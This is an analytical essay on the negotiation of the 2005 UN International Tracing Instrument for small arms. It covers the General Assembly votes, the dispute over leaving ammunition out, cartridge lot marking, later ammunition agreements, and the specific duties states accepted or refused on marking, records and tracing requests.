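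Any supporter of a treaty could have blocked the political text, just as opponents had blocked the treaty. The question would then have gone to the General Assembly, which can vote and where treaty supporters had a majority. But a government could sincerely want a treaty and still choose not to block the political text. Suppose, with invented figures, that it values a treaty at 10 points, a political text at 6 and no instrument at 0, and that a referral would end in either a treaty or nothing. It gains from blocking the political text only if it thinks the chance of a treaty is above 60 per cent.

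Opponents of a treaty faced an easier choice. The second option gave them a text they could accept, and they could have tolerated the third as long as the General Assembly kept to consensus.

The African and Latin American groups said immediately after the decision that they were disappointed. At the next meeting on the Programme of Action, in July, several speakers still hoped for a legally binding instrument, according to the United Nations. The chairman of that meeting acknowledged that many regretted the non-binding form, according to the news agency IPS.

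### The votes of October and December 2005

The working group could only recommend the text, so the General Assembly still had to adopt it. Switzerland introduced the draft decision in the First Committee, and the United States, Israel and Japan co-sponsored it. On 27 October 2005, the committee approved it by 145 votes to none, with 25 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). All the abstaining states except Cambodia were Latin American or Caribbean.

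| States | Form they wanted in the talks | First Committee vote, 27 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Political | In favour, as co-sponsor |
| Israel and Japan | Political, with hesitation | In favour, as co-sponsors |
| Egypt | Political, with hesitation | In favour |
| EU members | Treaty | All 25 in favour, 24 of them as co-sponsors |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Treaty | No abstentions, 15 co-sponsors |
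| Latin America and the Caribbean | Treaty | 24 abstentions, 6 in favour, 3 absent |

The main opponent of a treaty thus sponsored the result, while a large part of the group of states that wanted a treaty withheld its support. The EU regretted that the text was not legally binding but supported it and hoped states would strengthen it later. Guyana also voted in favour, although it said a legally binding text would have shown a stronger commitment.

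Jamaica, which abstained, said it was profoundly disappointed. Its representative argued that the main burden should fall on the countries that produce small arms, and that the Instrument's obligations on them were too weak. She also objected that Jamaica was being asked to carry out provisions weaker than its existing obligations, but said it would implement them anyway. Uruguay, speaking for the South American trade bloc Mercosur and several other Latin American states, regretted that the Instrument was not legally binding and did not cover ammunition.

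The Caribbean Community more directly blamed "the obstructive tactics of a very few delegations" and said that their reasons were still unclear, in a statement that Disarmament Diplomacy's *2005 First Committee Resolutions* (2005) prints in full. It thought that all states, large or small, would benefit from better control of small arms. After two years of argument, these governments evidently either were not persuaded by the American case for a political text or did not believe that it was the real reason.

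Mexico and France gave their explanations in a debate on a companion resolution, which included a paragraph calling on all states to implement the Instrument. Mexico wanted the paragraph to also mention the binding regional and global agreements on marking and tracing. According to the Mexican representative, the sponsors answered that they could not include his amendments unless he guaranteed that every member state would accept them. He called this "highly irregular" and said that Mexico had to observe the highest standards and could not agree to non-binding instruments based on "least common denominator standards". He was partly objecting to consensus itself, because the sponsors' condition would let a single state block any amendment.

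The committee voted separately on the paragraph calling on all states to implement the Instrument, and kept it by 162 votes to none, with only Mexico and Jamaica abstaining. The other 23 states that abstained on the Instrument voted for the paragraph, so they were evidently protesting against the Instrument's form and did not intend to ignore it. Johnson (2005), in *UN First Committee, Sombre and Divided*, likewise read the two abstentions on the paragraph as a protest against the Instrument's lack of legal force. The United States did not vote on the paragraph. It had asked for a postponement to study the resolution's cost, but a UN legal adviser had ruled that the committee could not interrupt a vote once it had begun.

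Some governments feared that a non-binding text would set a bad precedent. France's representative replied that it might, but that states that broke the consensus on small arms were setting "a far more noxious precedent". France feared that small arms talks would no longer have every state's support if the majority began to vote, while Mexico feared that the talks would produce little of value if the majority always gave way.

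None of these statements explains why Latin American states abstained when African and European ones did not. Mexico's and Jamaica's remarks suggest that it was partly because the Instrument was weaker than the legally binding firearms convention of the Organization of American States, which many countries in the region had already accepted. But this can't be a complete explanation, because southern African states also had a binding regional protocol and voted in favour. The Latin American governments may also have coordinated their votes, since many of them spoke through Mercosur or joined its statement.

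The General Assembly adopted the Instrument on 8 December 2005 by 151 votes to none, with 25 abstentions, the same number as in October. The official record of the UN General Assembly shows that Cambodia, which had abstained in October, voted in favour, while Trinidad and Tobago, which had been absent, abstained. All the abstentions came from Latin America and the Caribbean, where only seven states voted for the text. The Assembly adopted the companion resolution without a vote, and no state asked for a separate vote on its call to implement the Instrument. Mexico joined the consensus but repeated that states were adopting instruments "on the basis of the lowest common denominator".

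## Why was ammunition left out?

The United States and the European Union took opposite sides on ammunition, as they had on the treaty. The EU wanted the Instrument to cover it and the United States did not. This time more governments sided with the United States. Small Arms Survey reports that most other delegations took one side or the other and only a handful were flexible, but it names no other opponents. *The traceability of ammunition* (Martinot and Berkol, 2008) lists the fiercest opponents of international ammunition controls in UN talks as Israel, Egypt, the United States, Iran, Pakistan, India, Russia, China and Cuba. Martinot and Berkol wrote for GRIP, which campaigned for such controls, and they do not explain what each government argued.

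Opponents in the working group relied on a procedural argument about the mandate. The United States also had practical objections that did not depend on the mandate.

### What the mandate covered

The General Assembly had told the group to negotiate an instrument on "illicit small arms and light weapons". Opponents of including ammunition said the talks could not cover it because the mandate did not mention it. Supporters answered that "small arms and light weapons" already included ammunition, because a UN expert panel had defined the term that way in 1997.

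Christophe Carle, then UNIDIR's deputy director, traced this dispute in the institute's 2006 collection. The 1997 panel had called ammunition and explosives an integral part of the small arms used in conflicts and recommended a UN study. The study, published in 1999, covered ammunition and explosives together, which Carle thinks did harm because it made ammunition look like a side issue. A rifle is useless without cartridges of the right calibre but has no such link with explosives. Later that year, a second expert panel only "took note" of the study and ignored its points on marking and tracing. The 2001 Programme of Action contains nothing substantive about ammunition.

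Both sides could cite the report of the 2002–2003 expert group, which mentioned ammunition in its section on definitions but not in its recommendations.

Neither reading of the mandate was clearly wrong. The UN's own definition supported including ammunition. But the Firearms Protocol names ammunition separately from firearms, which suggests that governments mention it when they intend to regulate it. Naming ammunition in the December 2003 resolution would have settled the matter, but a government that objected to including it in 2005 would presumably have objected then too.

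The expert group's silence on ammunition also made drafting harder. Delegates could copy the group's minimum standards for weapons, but they would have had to write the rules for ammunition themselves, and cartridges differ from weapons most in marking. Thalmann still included provisions on ammunition in all three of his drafts.

### The American objections

The United States explained its position at length in 2012, in Thomas Countryman's *Statement at the UN Conference on the Arms Trade Treaty*. Countryman, the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, said that nobody should be surprised by the position, since the United States had taken the same view in discussions of the Instrument and the Programme of Action. He was speaking seven years after the tracing talks, about a treaty on arms transfers, so his statement is good evidence of American thinking but not a record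 of what US diplomats told the working group.

He called ammunition "fungible, consumable, reloadable" and said that there was no practical way to mark it for tracking. It is fungible because one cartridge of a given calibre works as well as another. It is consumable because a cartridge fires only once, whereas a rifle may pass from owner to owner for decades. It is reloadable because the metal case survives the shot, and someone can fit it with a new primer, powder and bullet.

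Countryman also pointed to the volume of ammunition, which is produced and transferred "in the billions of rounds per year". Someone would have to license and record all of it, and because every state imports ammunition, every state would bear the cost. He said the United States had found that controlling ammunition sales as strictly as gun sales did little to help police, and had dropped most of its domestic ammunition controls. He accepted that illicit ammunition was a problem, and said his department had paid to destroy more than 90,000 tons of surplus or poorly guarded stock since 2003. But for at least a year, he said, the United States had asked other governments for a proposal that was both practical and effective, and it had received "no substantive responses".

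The fact that ammunition gets used up can equally support controls. A fired cartridge has a short history, so there is less to trace, but an armed group that fires its cartridges has to find more. *Scope for International Minimum Standards on Tracing Illicit SALW Ammunition* (Anders 2005), which GRIP published on the day the final session opened, called the supply of illicit ammunition a key factor in whether armed groups can keep a long war going. According to Anders, the same traffickers often move weapons and ammunition along the same routes, so a traced cartridge might also lead to a supplier of weapons. Carle adds that collecting the illicit weapons already in circulation is slow and difficult. Unlike a rule on marking new rifles, restricting new ammunition would affect those weapons at once.

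Reloading is a more serious difficulty. The marks on a reloaded cartridge identify the maker of the case and perhaps its first buyer, but not the person who assembled the round, so a trace could point to the wrong party. This matters most when the police have a single cartridge from a crime scene. Carle considers such objections irrelevant to wars, in which fighters use hundreds of thousands or millions of rounds and investigators can look for patterns. But governments intended the Instrument for crime as well as war, so the objection still applies to much of its intended use.

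The American experience with domestic controls is less relevant because it concerns sales within a country with a large civilian market. It offers little evidence on whether investigators could use a number on a cartridge to identify which army had lost a shipment.

### Marking by the batch

It seems practical to put useful marks on cartridges, since manufacturers already stamp nearly all of them. The headstamp is a ring of letters, numbers or symbols around the primer, at the base of the case. It is cheap to apply, and few people would risk chiselling it off live rounds, a few millimetres from the primer, in the quantities that a war requires. Carle thought that marking by production lot and an online register of manufacturers' codes would be enough to begin with.

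Most headstamps, though, contain too little information for a trace. The NATO standard consists of an approval symbol, a symbol for the manufacturer and the last two digits of the year. Martinot and Berkol report that makers usually put the lot number on the packaging, because the cartridge is small and many countries consider marking each one too expensive. Once the rounds are out of the packaging, an investigator can no longer tell which lot they came from.

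Even a lot number on the cartridge leads only to the factory, whose sales records may identify the first buyer. After that, the trace depends on paperwork, because a cartridge has no room for later owners to add marks like the import mark that state C might have stamped on the stolen rifle. Model legislation that experts drafted for the Organization of American States in 2006 would partly remedy this by having importers mark each box with their name and the country and year of import. Manufacturers would stamp the lot number on every cartridge.

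Brazil had passed a law on lot marking on 22 December 2003, one day before the General Assembly created the working group. Ammunition from the stocks of Brazil's security forces was reaching criminals, and legislators wanted to know which force was losing it. The law requires cartridges made in Brazil for the police and armed forces to carry the lot number. A decree of December 2004 added rules on packaging and records. Manufacturers and importers must supply a database with the buyer's name, the type of ammunition, the date of manufacture and the number of the transfer permit. They keep these data for ten years and then transfer them to a permanent national register.

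The main Brazilian manufacturer, CBC, marks its cartridges in two steps. Early in production, a die stamps the base of the case with the maker, the year and the lot. At that point CBC generally doesn't know who will buy the cartridge. Just before packing, when it does know, a laser engraves the lot number, a code for the buyer and an identifier unique to that cartridge in a groove near the base. If five police forces share a lot, an investigator can use the buyer's code to find out which of them received the cartridge. The metal is solid at the groove, so the engraving can be deep enough to resist removal.

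According to Martinot and Berkol, a machine with two laser heads can mark 240 cartridges a minute, and each head costs €70,000. At that rate, 35 machines running one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year could mark a billion cartridges annually. Their laser heads would cost about €4.9 million, or half a euro cent per cartridge even if the factory replaced them every year. This estimate excludes installation, maintenance and record-keeping. The figures also deserve some caution because the Walloon regional government sponsored the research and the Belgian company that developed the laser is based in Wallonia. Martinot and Berkol describe what the Brazilian law should achieve but give no count of successful traces. Still, a large manufacturer was already marking cartridges four years before the United States called it impractical.

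West African states adopted a similar idea in a treaty. The 2006 convention of their regional organisation, ECOWAS, names ammunition in its title, defines it and has specific provisions for marking it. The convention binds its parties, but it entered into force only in 2009, well after the tracing talks.

Governments have also agreed on worldwide safety rules for marking ammunition boxes. Under the UN's recommendations on transporting dangerous goods, each box carries a four-digit number for the type of ammunition and letters for the country and exporter. Companies keep registers for at least five years. The marks identify the packaging but not the cartridges inside. Control bodies can release the information only during an inquiry and with the consent of the ministries concerned. Martinot and Berkol suggested extending the system to the ammunition itself.

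### Billions of rounds

A tracing system would have to handle more cartridges than weapons, and figures that Carle collected from national statements give some idea of how many more. Governments made these statements in July 2005, at the first meeting on the Programme of Action after the tracing talks.

| Source of the report | Weapons | Rounds of ammunition | Rounds per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
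| Pakistan, confiscated 2003–2005 | 103,600 | 2,078,300 | 20 |
| Solomon Islands, collected and destroyed | over 3,600 | 306,700 | about 85 |
| Serbia and Montenegro, destroyed 2001–2004 | 100,000 | over 2 million | about 20 |
| South Africa, recovered January–May 2005 | 77,139 | over 1.2 million | about 16 |
| US-supported programmes in 23 countries, destroyed since 2001 | about 800,000 | 80 million | about 100 |

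These are stocks that authorities seized or destroyed. The ratio in annual production must be far higher, because a rifle can fire thousands of rounds and factories have to keep replacing the cartridges but not the rifle. Countryman's "billions" is consistent with this, although he gave no exact figure for ammunition and none for weapons.

Numbering cartridges by lot would remove much of the record-keeping burden. If factories produce a billion cartridges in lots of 100,000, they need 10,000 lot numbers, the same as the number of serial numbers in a single consignment of 10,000 rifles. Clerks must make further entries whenever somebody splits a lot, but they don't need a file for each cartridge. Tracing by lot is less precise, however. If an army spreads one lot over forty depots, investigators can use the number on a stolen cartridge to identify the army, but not the depot where the cartridge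 was diverted.

Lot marking therefore addresses most of the American argument about numbers, but not the complaint about licensing every shipment. Martinot and Berkol report that when a UN group of experts was studying ammunition stockpiles in 2008, some states, which they do not name, opposed any reference to lot marking, even as a way for governments to manage their own stocks. Those states could not claim that ammunition was outside the group's mandate, because it was the subject of the group's work. At least some governments evidently disliked lot marking itself, and the procedural argument of 2005 may have spared them from explaining why.

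### The deal of June 2005

On the last evening, after South Africa's attempts to broker a compromise, the working group agreed to leave ammunition out of the Instrument's commitments. In return, it made two concessions to those who wanted ammunition included.

The group's report to the General Assembly recommended that the UN address ammunition "in a comprehensive manner as part of a separate process". The recommendation is not part of the Instrument, and it set no date, mandate or legal form.

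The other was a line in the preamble. Since the second session, the drafts had stressed "the close association between illicit small arms and light weapons and their ammunition". In the final hours, the group replaced this with a broader call for states to address "all aspects relating to illicit small arms and light weapons" in a coordinated and comprehensive way. Small Arms Survey thought the new line might help governments that wanted ammunition in later negotiating mandates, but a preamble contains no commitments, and an opponent could again say that it did not mention ammunition.

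Carle objected to the combination of "comprehensive" and "separate". He argued that if governments had wanted a comprehensive approach, they would have dealt with weapons and ammunition together, above all in marking and tracing. He sarcastically proposed adding "But Not Their Ammunition" to the Instrument's official title. The word "ammunition" appears twice in the text, both times as part of the full name of the Firearms Protocol.

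At least 37 of the 77 published statements from the July meeting mentioned ammunition. Seven of them, including those of the European Union, Norway and Switzerland, expressed regret at its absence from the Instrument. The representative of the WFSA's group of manufacturers was satisfied with the omission and called the marking and tracing of ammunition "ill-timed and ill-conceived".

Small Arms Survey raised concerns about the deal's effect on other negotiations. Cartridges need different marks from rifles, so there was at least a technical reason to treat them separately in a tracing agreement. There is no such reason to separate them in controls on arms brokers or exports, but once the UN had a separate process for ammunition, governments could refer the subject there whenever it came up.

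### From surplus stocks to the Global Framework

The separate process began with the storage of ammunition and returned to tracing only much later. In October 2005, the General Assembly's First Committee took up a resolution on surplus stocks of conventional ammunition. The resolution recalled the working group's recommendation, but it covered ammunition of every calibre, including artillery shells and other large munitions, and addressed the problems caused by surplus stocks. UN experts who met in 2008 recommended a technical guide to managing stocks, and the UN later issued the International Ammunition Technical Guidelines, which states use voluntarily.

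Supporters also kept trying to bring ammunition into the Programme of Action. At a meeting in July 2008, Norway criticised the Instrument for leaving out ammunition and said laser marking could help prevent diversion. Bjertén (2025) writes in *The First Meeting of a New Global Framework on Ammunition*, published for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, that a small number of states blocked any recognition of ammunition for years. Disputes over ammunition prolonged the negotiations at the Programme's 2018 review conference. According to Bjertén, frustration with this minority led supporters to act in other forums.

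Germany led informal consultations in 2018 and 2019, and a second group of experts followed. In 2021, the General Assembly created an open-ended working group and told it to draw up "a set of political commitments" on ammunition. This mandate settled at the start whether the text would be legally binding and whether it would cover ammunition, the two questions that had nearly caused the tracing talks to fail. The new group used the same rules of procedure from the 2001 conference but let NGOs observe its open sessions. The Assembly had scheduled three five-day sessions and had to add a fourth.

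The group finished on 9 June 2023 and adopted its final report without a vote. The report, the UN General Assembly's *Open-ended working group to elaborate a set of political commitments* (2023), records that Russia and Belarus "disassociated themselves" from the result, which means they declared that they didn't support the agreement but let the other states adopt it. The General Assembly adopted the Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management that December, according to UNODA's guide for governments, *Implementing the Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management*.

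The Framework covers ammunition from manufacture to use or disposal and contains 15 objectives and 85 measures. Like the Instrument, it is only politically binding, but its commitments are looser. It is explicitly voluntary and divides its measures into "common" ones, which states commit to taking appropriate steps to achieve, and "additional possible" ones, which states may find useful. Many of the measures apply only where appropriate, feasible or consistent with national law.

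It does not require states to mark or trace ammunition. Objective 11 is to "enhance the marking and tracing of conventional ammunition under national ownership and control", which covers the state's own stocks, not cartridges in shops or private homes. Under Objective 7, states are to identify, classify and record these stocks, "as appropriate and consistent with national law". Such an inventory would help an investigator who had traced ammunition to the right army, but the text is voluntary and cannot oblige that army's government to answer a foreign request.

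Control Arms, a coalition that campaigns for stricter arms controls, says in *Background* (2025) that the Framework has "finally closed this long-standing policy gap". That is fair if the gap was the lack of a global agreement devoted to ammunition. For tracing, most of the gap remains, because the Framework has no tracing rules as firm as the Instrument's rules for weapons.

Support for the Framework has been broad. The UN General Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution, *Through-life conventional ammunition management* (2024), on 2 December 2024 by 182 votes to none, with three abstentions. At a preparatory meeting of states in New York in June 2025, Russia again dissociated itself from the outcome. The other states recommended a full meeting every six years, starting in 2027, and invited governments to submit a voluntary first overview of their work in 2026, with reports every two years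 from 2028. In August 2026, UNIDIR announced expert webinars to prepare for the 2027 meeting (*Supporting substantive preparations for the First Meeting of States*, 2026). According to Control Arms, the preparatory meeting also proposed two five-day meetings of technical experts after 2027, which could discuss marking and tracing technologies.

### Ammunition in treaties

Governments have accepted some legally binding duties on ammunition, but mostly lighter ones than for weapons. Under the Firearms Protocol, a party must license exports and imports of ammunition and punish illicit manufacture and trafficking, much as it must for firearms. The articles that make tracing possible are weaker for ammunition. The rule on records is looser, the duty to mark applies only to firearms, and the definition of tracing includes ammunition only "where possible". Parties must still cooperate in tracing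 ammunition, so Martinot and Berkol go slightly too far when they write that the Protocol's marking and tracing provisions do not cover it at all. Without a mark or a record, however, a state may be able to offer little help.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is more restrictive about ammunition. Article 3 requires each party to control exports of ammunition for the weapons that the treaty covers. Before authorising an export, the party must check that Article 6 does not prohibit it, for example because it would breach a UN arms embargo, and must assess under Article 7 the risk that the buyer will misuse the goods. The treaty's articles on imports, transit, brokering, diversion and records apply only to the weapons. A government that authorises a shipment of rifles and cartridges must therefore assess both, but must keep a record only of the rifles.

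In 2012 the United States opposed any inclusion of ammunition, but in 2013 it voted for this text. The text met much of what Countryman had asked for, since it kept the burden small and contained no duty to mark or record ammunition. The vote shows that the American position on export licences was more flexible than his statement suggests.

Regional treaties vary more in how they treat ammunition. The Organization of American States convention covers its import, export and transit. The southern African protocol includes it in controls on manufacture, trafficking and possession. The Nairobi Protocol, for eastern Africa, mentions ammunition but sets no detailed standards for it.

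| Agreement | Legal form | Marks on ammunition | Records of ammunition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms Protocol, 2001 | Treaty | Not required | "Where appropriate and feasible" |
| The Instrument, 2005 | Political | Not covered | Not covered |
| ECOWAS convention, 2006 | Treaty | Specific provision | Not compared here |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Treaty | Not required | Not required |
| Global Framework, 2023 | Political and voluntary | An aim, for state-owned stocks | An aim, for state-owned stocks |

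In the global agreements, governments have been more willing to license shipments of ammunition than to mark the cartridges or record who receives them. One licence can cover a million rounds and leaves the factory's production line unchanged. West Africa is the main exception, perhaps because its states buy much of their ammunition abroad, so foreign factories would do most of the marking. But the ECOWAS convention cannot bind manufacturers outside the region, so its members can only refuse to buy from those that don't comply.

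## What did states accept for each individual weapon, and what did they refuse?

States negotiated each duty in the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* separately, and the wording shows how each negotiation ended. Most of the duties that states accepted in full say, without qualification, that states "will" act. Where some governments resisted, the group added "to the extent possible" or wrote that states "should" act. The Instrument does not allocate costs, so the last column below lists whoever would normally do the work.

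| Subject | Earlier standard or demand | Outcome | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark at manufacture | Unique mark, as in the Firearms Protocol | Accepted | Manufacturers |
| Mark at import | Compulsory, as in the Firearms Protocol | "To the extent possible" | Importers or the importing state |
| Government weapons | Exemption for many state transfers | No exemption, but old stocks need only be "duly marked" | Armed forces and police |
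| Records | Ten years in the Firearms Protocol; many states wanted no limit | At least 30 years for manufacture, 20 for the rest | Manufacturers, dealers and state registries |
| Answers to tracing requests | One general provision in the Firearms Protocol | Accepted, with grounds for refusal | The state that receives the request |
| Requests from peacekeepers | A right to send them | Refused | The state that receives the request |
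| Central body | A register and agency, or at least a clearing house | Refused | A new institution, which states would have to fund |
| Technical annexes | Voluntary guidance and standard forms | Refused | Negotiators |
| Contact points and reports | Voluntary reports under the Programme of Action | Accepted, with reports every two years | Ministries |
| Aid to poorer states | Strong commitments | Donors will "seriously consider" it | Donor states |

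### Military weapons or all weapons

Each of these duties depends on what counts as a small arm or light weapon, which states did not settle until the last afternoon of the negotiations. Several states wanted to limit the Instrument to weapons "manufactured to military specifications". UN experts had used the phrase since 1997. Carle notes in UNIDIR's collection that in 1999 a second panel recommended that the 2001 conference focus mainly on such weapons. The expert group on tracing repeated the phrase in 2003.

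Other delegations pointed out that the 1997 panel had used these words because its mandate was to study the weapons used in conflicts that the UN was dealing with. They argued that the same words in a tracing agreement would exclude most civilian weapons. If police seized a smuggled hunting rifle, for example, their government could not have used the Instrument to trace it, and the agreement would have done little against crime.

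According to Small Arms Survey, these arguments prevailed. It probably helped that the Firearms Protocol already covered civilian firearms, so a narrower definition would have been a step back from a treaty that the General Assembly had adopted four years earlier. The wider scope also created little extra work for governments, since most of it fell on commercial manufacturers, many of whom presumably numbered their guns already. The states that lost the argument got their phrase into the preamble, where it restricts nothing. The preamble mentions illicit weapons "including but not limited to those manufactured to military specifications".

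States also disagreed about whether to start from the 1997 panel's definition or the Protocol's, and Brazil brokered a combination. The group took a technical description from the Protocol and removed the word "barrelled" so that the definition would cover missiles launched from a tube. It took lists of typical weapons from the panel and made them illustrative, so a new kind of weapon falls under the Instrument if it fits the general description. The definition covers weapons for a crew of two or three, but not those that need a vehicle, such as large recoilless rifles. It also excludes antiques, though no weapon made after 1899 can count as one. Small Arms Survey ranks the definition among the group's most important achievements.

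### Marks at the factory

Under paragraph 8, a state must require every new weapon to carry the manufacturer's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. Countries that used geometric symbols could keep them if they added a code from which every other state could readily identify the country of manufacture. Most of this comes from the Firearms Protocol, with small improvements. The Protocol allowed either the country or the place of manufacture, whereas the Instrument requires the country, which an investigator needs in order to know where to send a request. States also agreed to encourage manufacturers to mark the year, model and calibre. These details would help with the vague "AK-47" entries that made many weapons in Liberia untraceable.

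The unique mark should go on a part whose destruction would permanently disable the weapon, such as the frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism. A trafficker can replace a numbered barrel more easily than a numbered receiver. States may choose whether to require marks on the barrel or slide as well.

The choice between stamping, engraving and laser etching is a "national prerogative", as long as the marks are easy to see, readable and durable. Governments can therefore set their own technical standards and leave companies to meet them. The US government reported in *Marking of All SALW at Time of Manufacture* (2007) that its firearms agency had set a height of 1/16 inch (1.6 millimetres) and a depth of 0.003 inches (0.08 millimetres) for the marks that licensed manufacturers and importers had to apply.

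### Marks at the border

The Firearms Protocol makes import marks compulsory, while the expert group had recommended them only "if necessary". Belgium helped the working group reach a compromise between the two. States will require a simple mark showing the country of import "to the extent possible", and the year "where possible". They need not mark museum pieces or weapons imported temporarily for a lawful purpose, such as a sports shooter's rifle.

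That qualifier does not apply when a weapon arrives without any unique mark, in which case the importing state must require one. Governments thus accepted a firm duty for the few imported weapons that would otherwise be untraceable, and a qualified one for the rest.

Import marking puts more of the cost on importing countries than factory marking does. A country that makes no weapons has nothing to do under the factory rule, but under an import rule it must have every pistol it buys for its police unpacked, stamped and registered, perhaps without suitable equipment. It could ask the factory to add the mark before delivery, but would probably pay a higher price. Small Arms Survey reports that many countries were worried about these costs and at first unwilling to accept even the final wording. It still considers the lack of a compulsory import mark a key weakness of the Instrument.

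Batchelor and McDonald, in their article for UNIDIR, think the recommendation partly makes up for being weaker than the Protocol's rule because it applies to every UN member, while the Protocol binds only its parties. But those parties already had to mark imports, so the recommendation matters only for other states, and any of them can say that marking was not possible.

### The state's own weapons

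The Firearms Protocol has a clause that excludes many government transfers, and some delegations wanted to copy it into the Instrument, which would have left the same gap. Small Arms Survey describes the dispute as one of the most serious over the general provisions. The group instead wrote that the Instrument does not restrict states' right to acquire, make, transfer and keep weapons for their defence and security. This wording exempts no weapons from marking, so a new army rifle must carry the same marks as a new hunting rifle.

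States set a looser standard for weapons they already held. Under paragraph 8(d), they must ensure that weapons in the possession of their armed and security forces at the time of adoption are "duly marked", but the marks "do not necessarily" have to meet the factory standard. The marks need not show the country or, apparently, even be unique. If two depots number their rifles separately, each may have a rifle with the number 1207. If one turns up abroad with no other mark, investigators can't tell which country to ask.

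The rule also covers only weapons that the forces hold "for their own use". Small Arms Survey calls this a potential loophole, since a government could argue that the rule does not apply to surplus rifles awaiting sale. This matters because leaks from government stocks are a key source of weapons for war zones and the illicit market. But a stricter rule would have required armies to take old weapons out of storage, inspect them and stamp those without adequate marks.

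Two other rules are firmer. When a state transfers an inadequately marked weapon from its stocks to permanent civilian use, it must ensure that the weapon has a mark identifying the country. This rule does not cover weapons stolen from the stocks, which may have no such mark. States must also either mark and record or destroy every illicit weapon found on their territory, and must store it securely until they do. The Firearms Protocol required states only to mark the confiscated weapons they did not destroy, and it did not require secure storage.

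### Records for twenty and thirty years

The Instrument has only three paragraphs on records. Small Arms Survey explains that record-keeping touches on civilian gun ownership, which governments regard as a domestic matter, and that many states also faced constitutional constraints. Each state chooses its own method, so one may have a national database while another leaves paper files with its army, police and gun dealers. Whichever method it chooses, a state must have accurate and comprehensive records of all marked weapons within its territory, including the army's.

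States were more ambitious about how long to keep the records. The expert group had suggested keeping them "as long as needed for the purposes of tracing" but let each government decide what that meant. Many delegations in the working group wanted records kept indefinitely, or at least for much longer than the Protocol's ten years. The group agreed that all records should be kept indefinitely "to the extent possible", with a minimum of 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 years for all others.

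In the earlier example, state A exports a rifle in 2006, B re-exports it in 2014, and a ten-year rule lets A destroy its file in 2016. If A also made the rifle in 2006, the Instrument requires A to keep the manufacturing record until 2036 and the export record until 2026. B must keep its own export record until 2034. If police in D seize the rifle in 2020, the trace can succeed without an import mark. If they seize it in 2030, A can still confirm that it made the rifle, but may no longer have a record that it went to B. Keeping the manufacturing record ten years longer than the export record is of little help to D unless the manufacturing record names the buyer.

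Manufacturers and dealers bear much of the cost of storing records. If they go out of business, the state must require them to hand over their records in accordance with its national law. The retention periods apply only from the adoption of the Instrument, so a government that had already destroyed its old records had not broken any commitment.

The Control Arms press release *UN "Deal" on Arms Controls Means* (2005) called the agreement "toothless" but counted the 20-year rule and the rule on illicit weapons among the few steps forward.

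### Answers and refusals

States went furthest beyond earlier agreements in their rules on tracing requests. The requesting state must describe the weapon and its marks, explain why the weapon is illicit and say how it will use the answer. The receiving state must acknowledge the request "within a reasonable time" and provide all available information relevant to the trace. The Instrument sets no deadline in days. States limited the duty to relevant information because many delegations feared that other governments would send requests for political purposes.

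The requesting state decides whether the weapon is illicit. The receiving state may ask for missing details, but Small Arms Survey stresses that the receiving state may not refuse to answer because it disagrees or thinks the request contains too little information. Without this rule, a government could turn every request into an argument about whether the original sale was legal.

Paragraph 22 nevertheless allows a state to delay, restrict or refuse an answer if

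- the answer would compromise an ongoing criminal investigation;
- the answer would violate a law that protects confidential information;
- the requesting state cannot guarantee confidentiality; or
- the state has reasons of national security consistent with the UN Charter.

An earlier draft would have let states withhold information for any "breach of domestic law". The negotiators narrowed this to laws on confidential information, although a state with a broad secrecy law can still withhold a great deal. The national security ground for refusal had wide support and was not a concession to one or two stubborn governments. It came from the expert group's report, and the General Assembly had told the negotiators to respect states' security interests.

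Control Arms called the national security ground for refusing a loophole that would be convenient for governments selling weapons to oppressive regimes. Small Arms Survey agrees that paragraph 22 gives a state broad room to evade its commitment, but sees a check in paragraph 23, which requires a state that refuses to give its reasons and allows the requesting state to ask for clarification.

The check is weak. Suppose A secretly supplied the rifle to an armed group abroad and refuses to answer D on grounds of national security. D knows which ground A has used and may suspect that A has something to hide. But the Instrument doesn't specify how detailed A's reasons must be, and no outside body can examine whether they are genuine. D can only ask again or complain to other governments. Still, D would have learned less from silence, which could also mean that A had lost the file or never received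 the letter.

### Requests from peacekeepers

At the first session, delegations disagreed about whether anyone other than a state should have the right to request traces. The dispute came to centre on UN peacekeeping operations and lasted until the final evening. Under the agreed text, only states may request traces, and states promise answers only to "other States". The operative provisions mention peacekeeping only once, in protecting states' right to have weapons for it.

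The omission matters most where a government has collapsed and no authority is left to send a tracing request to the country of manufacture. UN sanctions panels have no right to answers under the Instrument. The panel that traced Serbian rifles in Liberia in 2003 depended on Belgrade's willingness to help, and the Instrument would not have changed that. A state could make the request on a panel's behalf, but the country that supplies the information may forbid the state to share it.

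Small Arms Survey identifies several ways around the problem. A state may answer peacekeepers voluntarily, and the Security Council can order states to help an operation or a sanctions committee. INTERPOL can work directly with a mission's civilian police, as it was doing in Kosovo. The working group recommended that the UN consider the matter further, and Thalmann repeated this to states in July 2005, according to the United Nations' *Global standard for tracing weapons, tighter import/export controls among issues raised*.

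Neither of the detailed histories explains why some states objected. Those states may have been more willing to share records with one government, under conditions they could set, than with a UN operation whose findings might reach the Security Council and the public.

### No central register

The most ambitious proposals for a central body came from outside government. *Marking and Tracing of Small Arms and Light Weapons*, Berkol's study for GRIP, recommended a common register of all weapons transactions, open to states and eventually to authorised investigators. It also proposed an international agency to collect information on transfers, check what happened to weapons after delivery and investigate any that went astray. GRIP also drafted a model convention on marking, registration and tracing and gave it to the expert group and to national delegations.

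If A, B and C had reported every transfer to such a register, D could have found the stolen rifle's last legal owner in C with a single search. Under the Instrument, D may need to write to all three. But the register would have required governments to disclose their arms purchases in advance, including those for their armies, whereas a tracing request concerns weapons that have already gone missing.

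The idea had almost no support in the working group. At the first session, states unanimously preferred to rely on existing organisations, and hardly any wanted even a small clearing house to pass on information. They gave the UN Secretariat only supporting tasks, such as facilitating aid and helping governments deal with one another directly. Each state must name one or more national contact points and tell the Secretariat how it marks the country of manufacture or import, and the Secretariat circulates this information. An investigator can use it to interpret a mark and find the right office abroad, but not to look up a particular weapon. INTERPOL may help with a trace if the state concerned asks it to.

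States also dropped the technical annexes, a more modest form of standardisation for which several had submitted written proposals. The annexes would have been voluntary, so states probably dropped them more because of the time needed to agree on them than because of the burden of using them.

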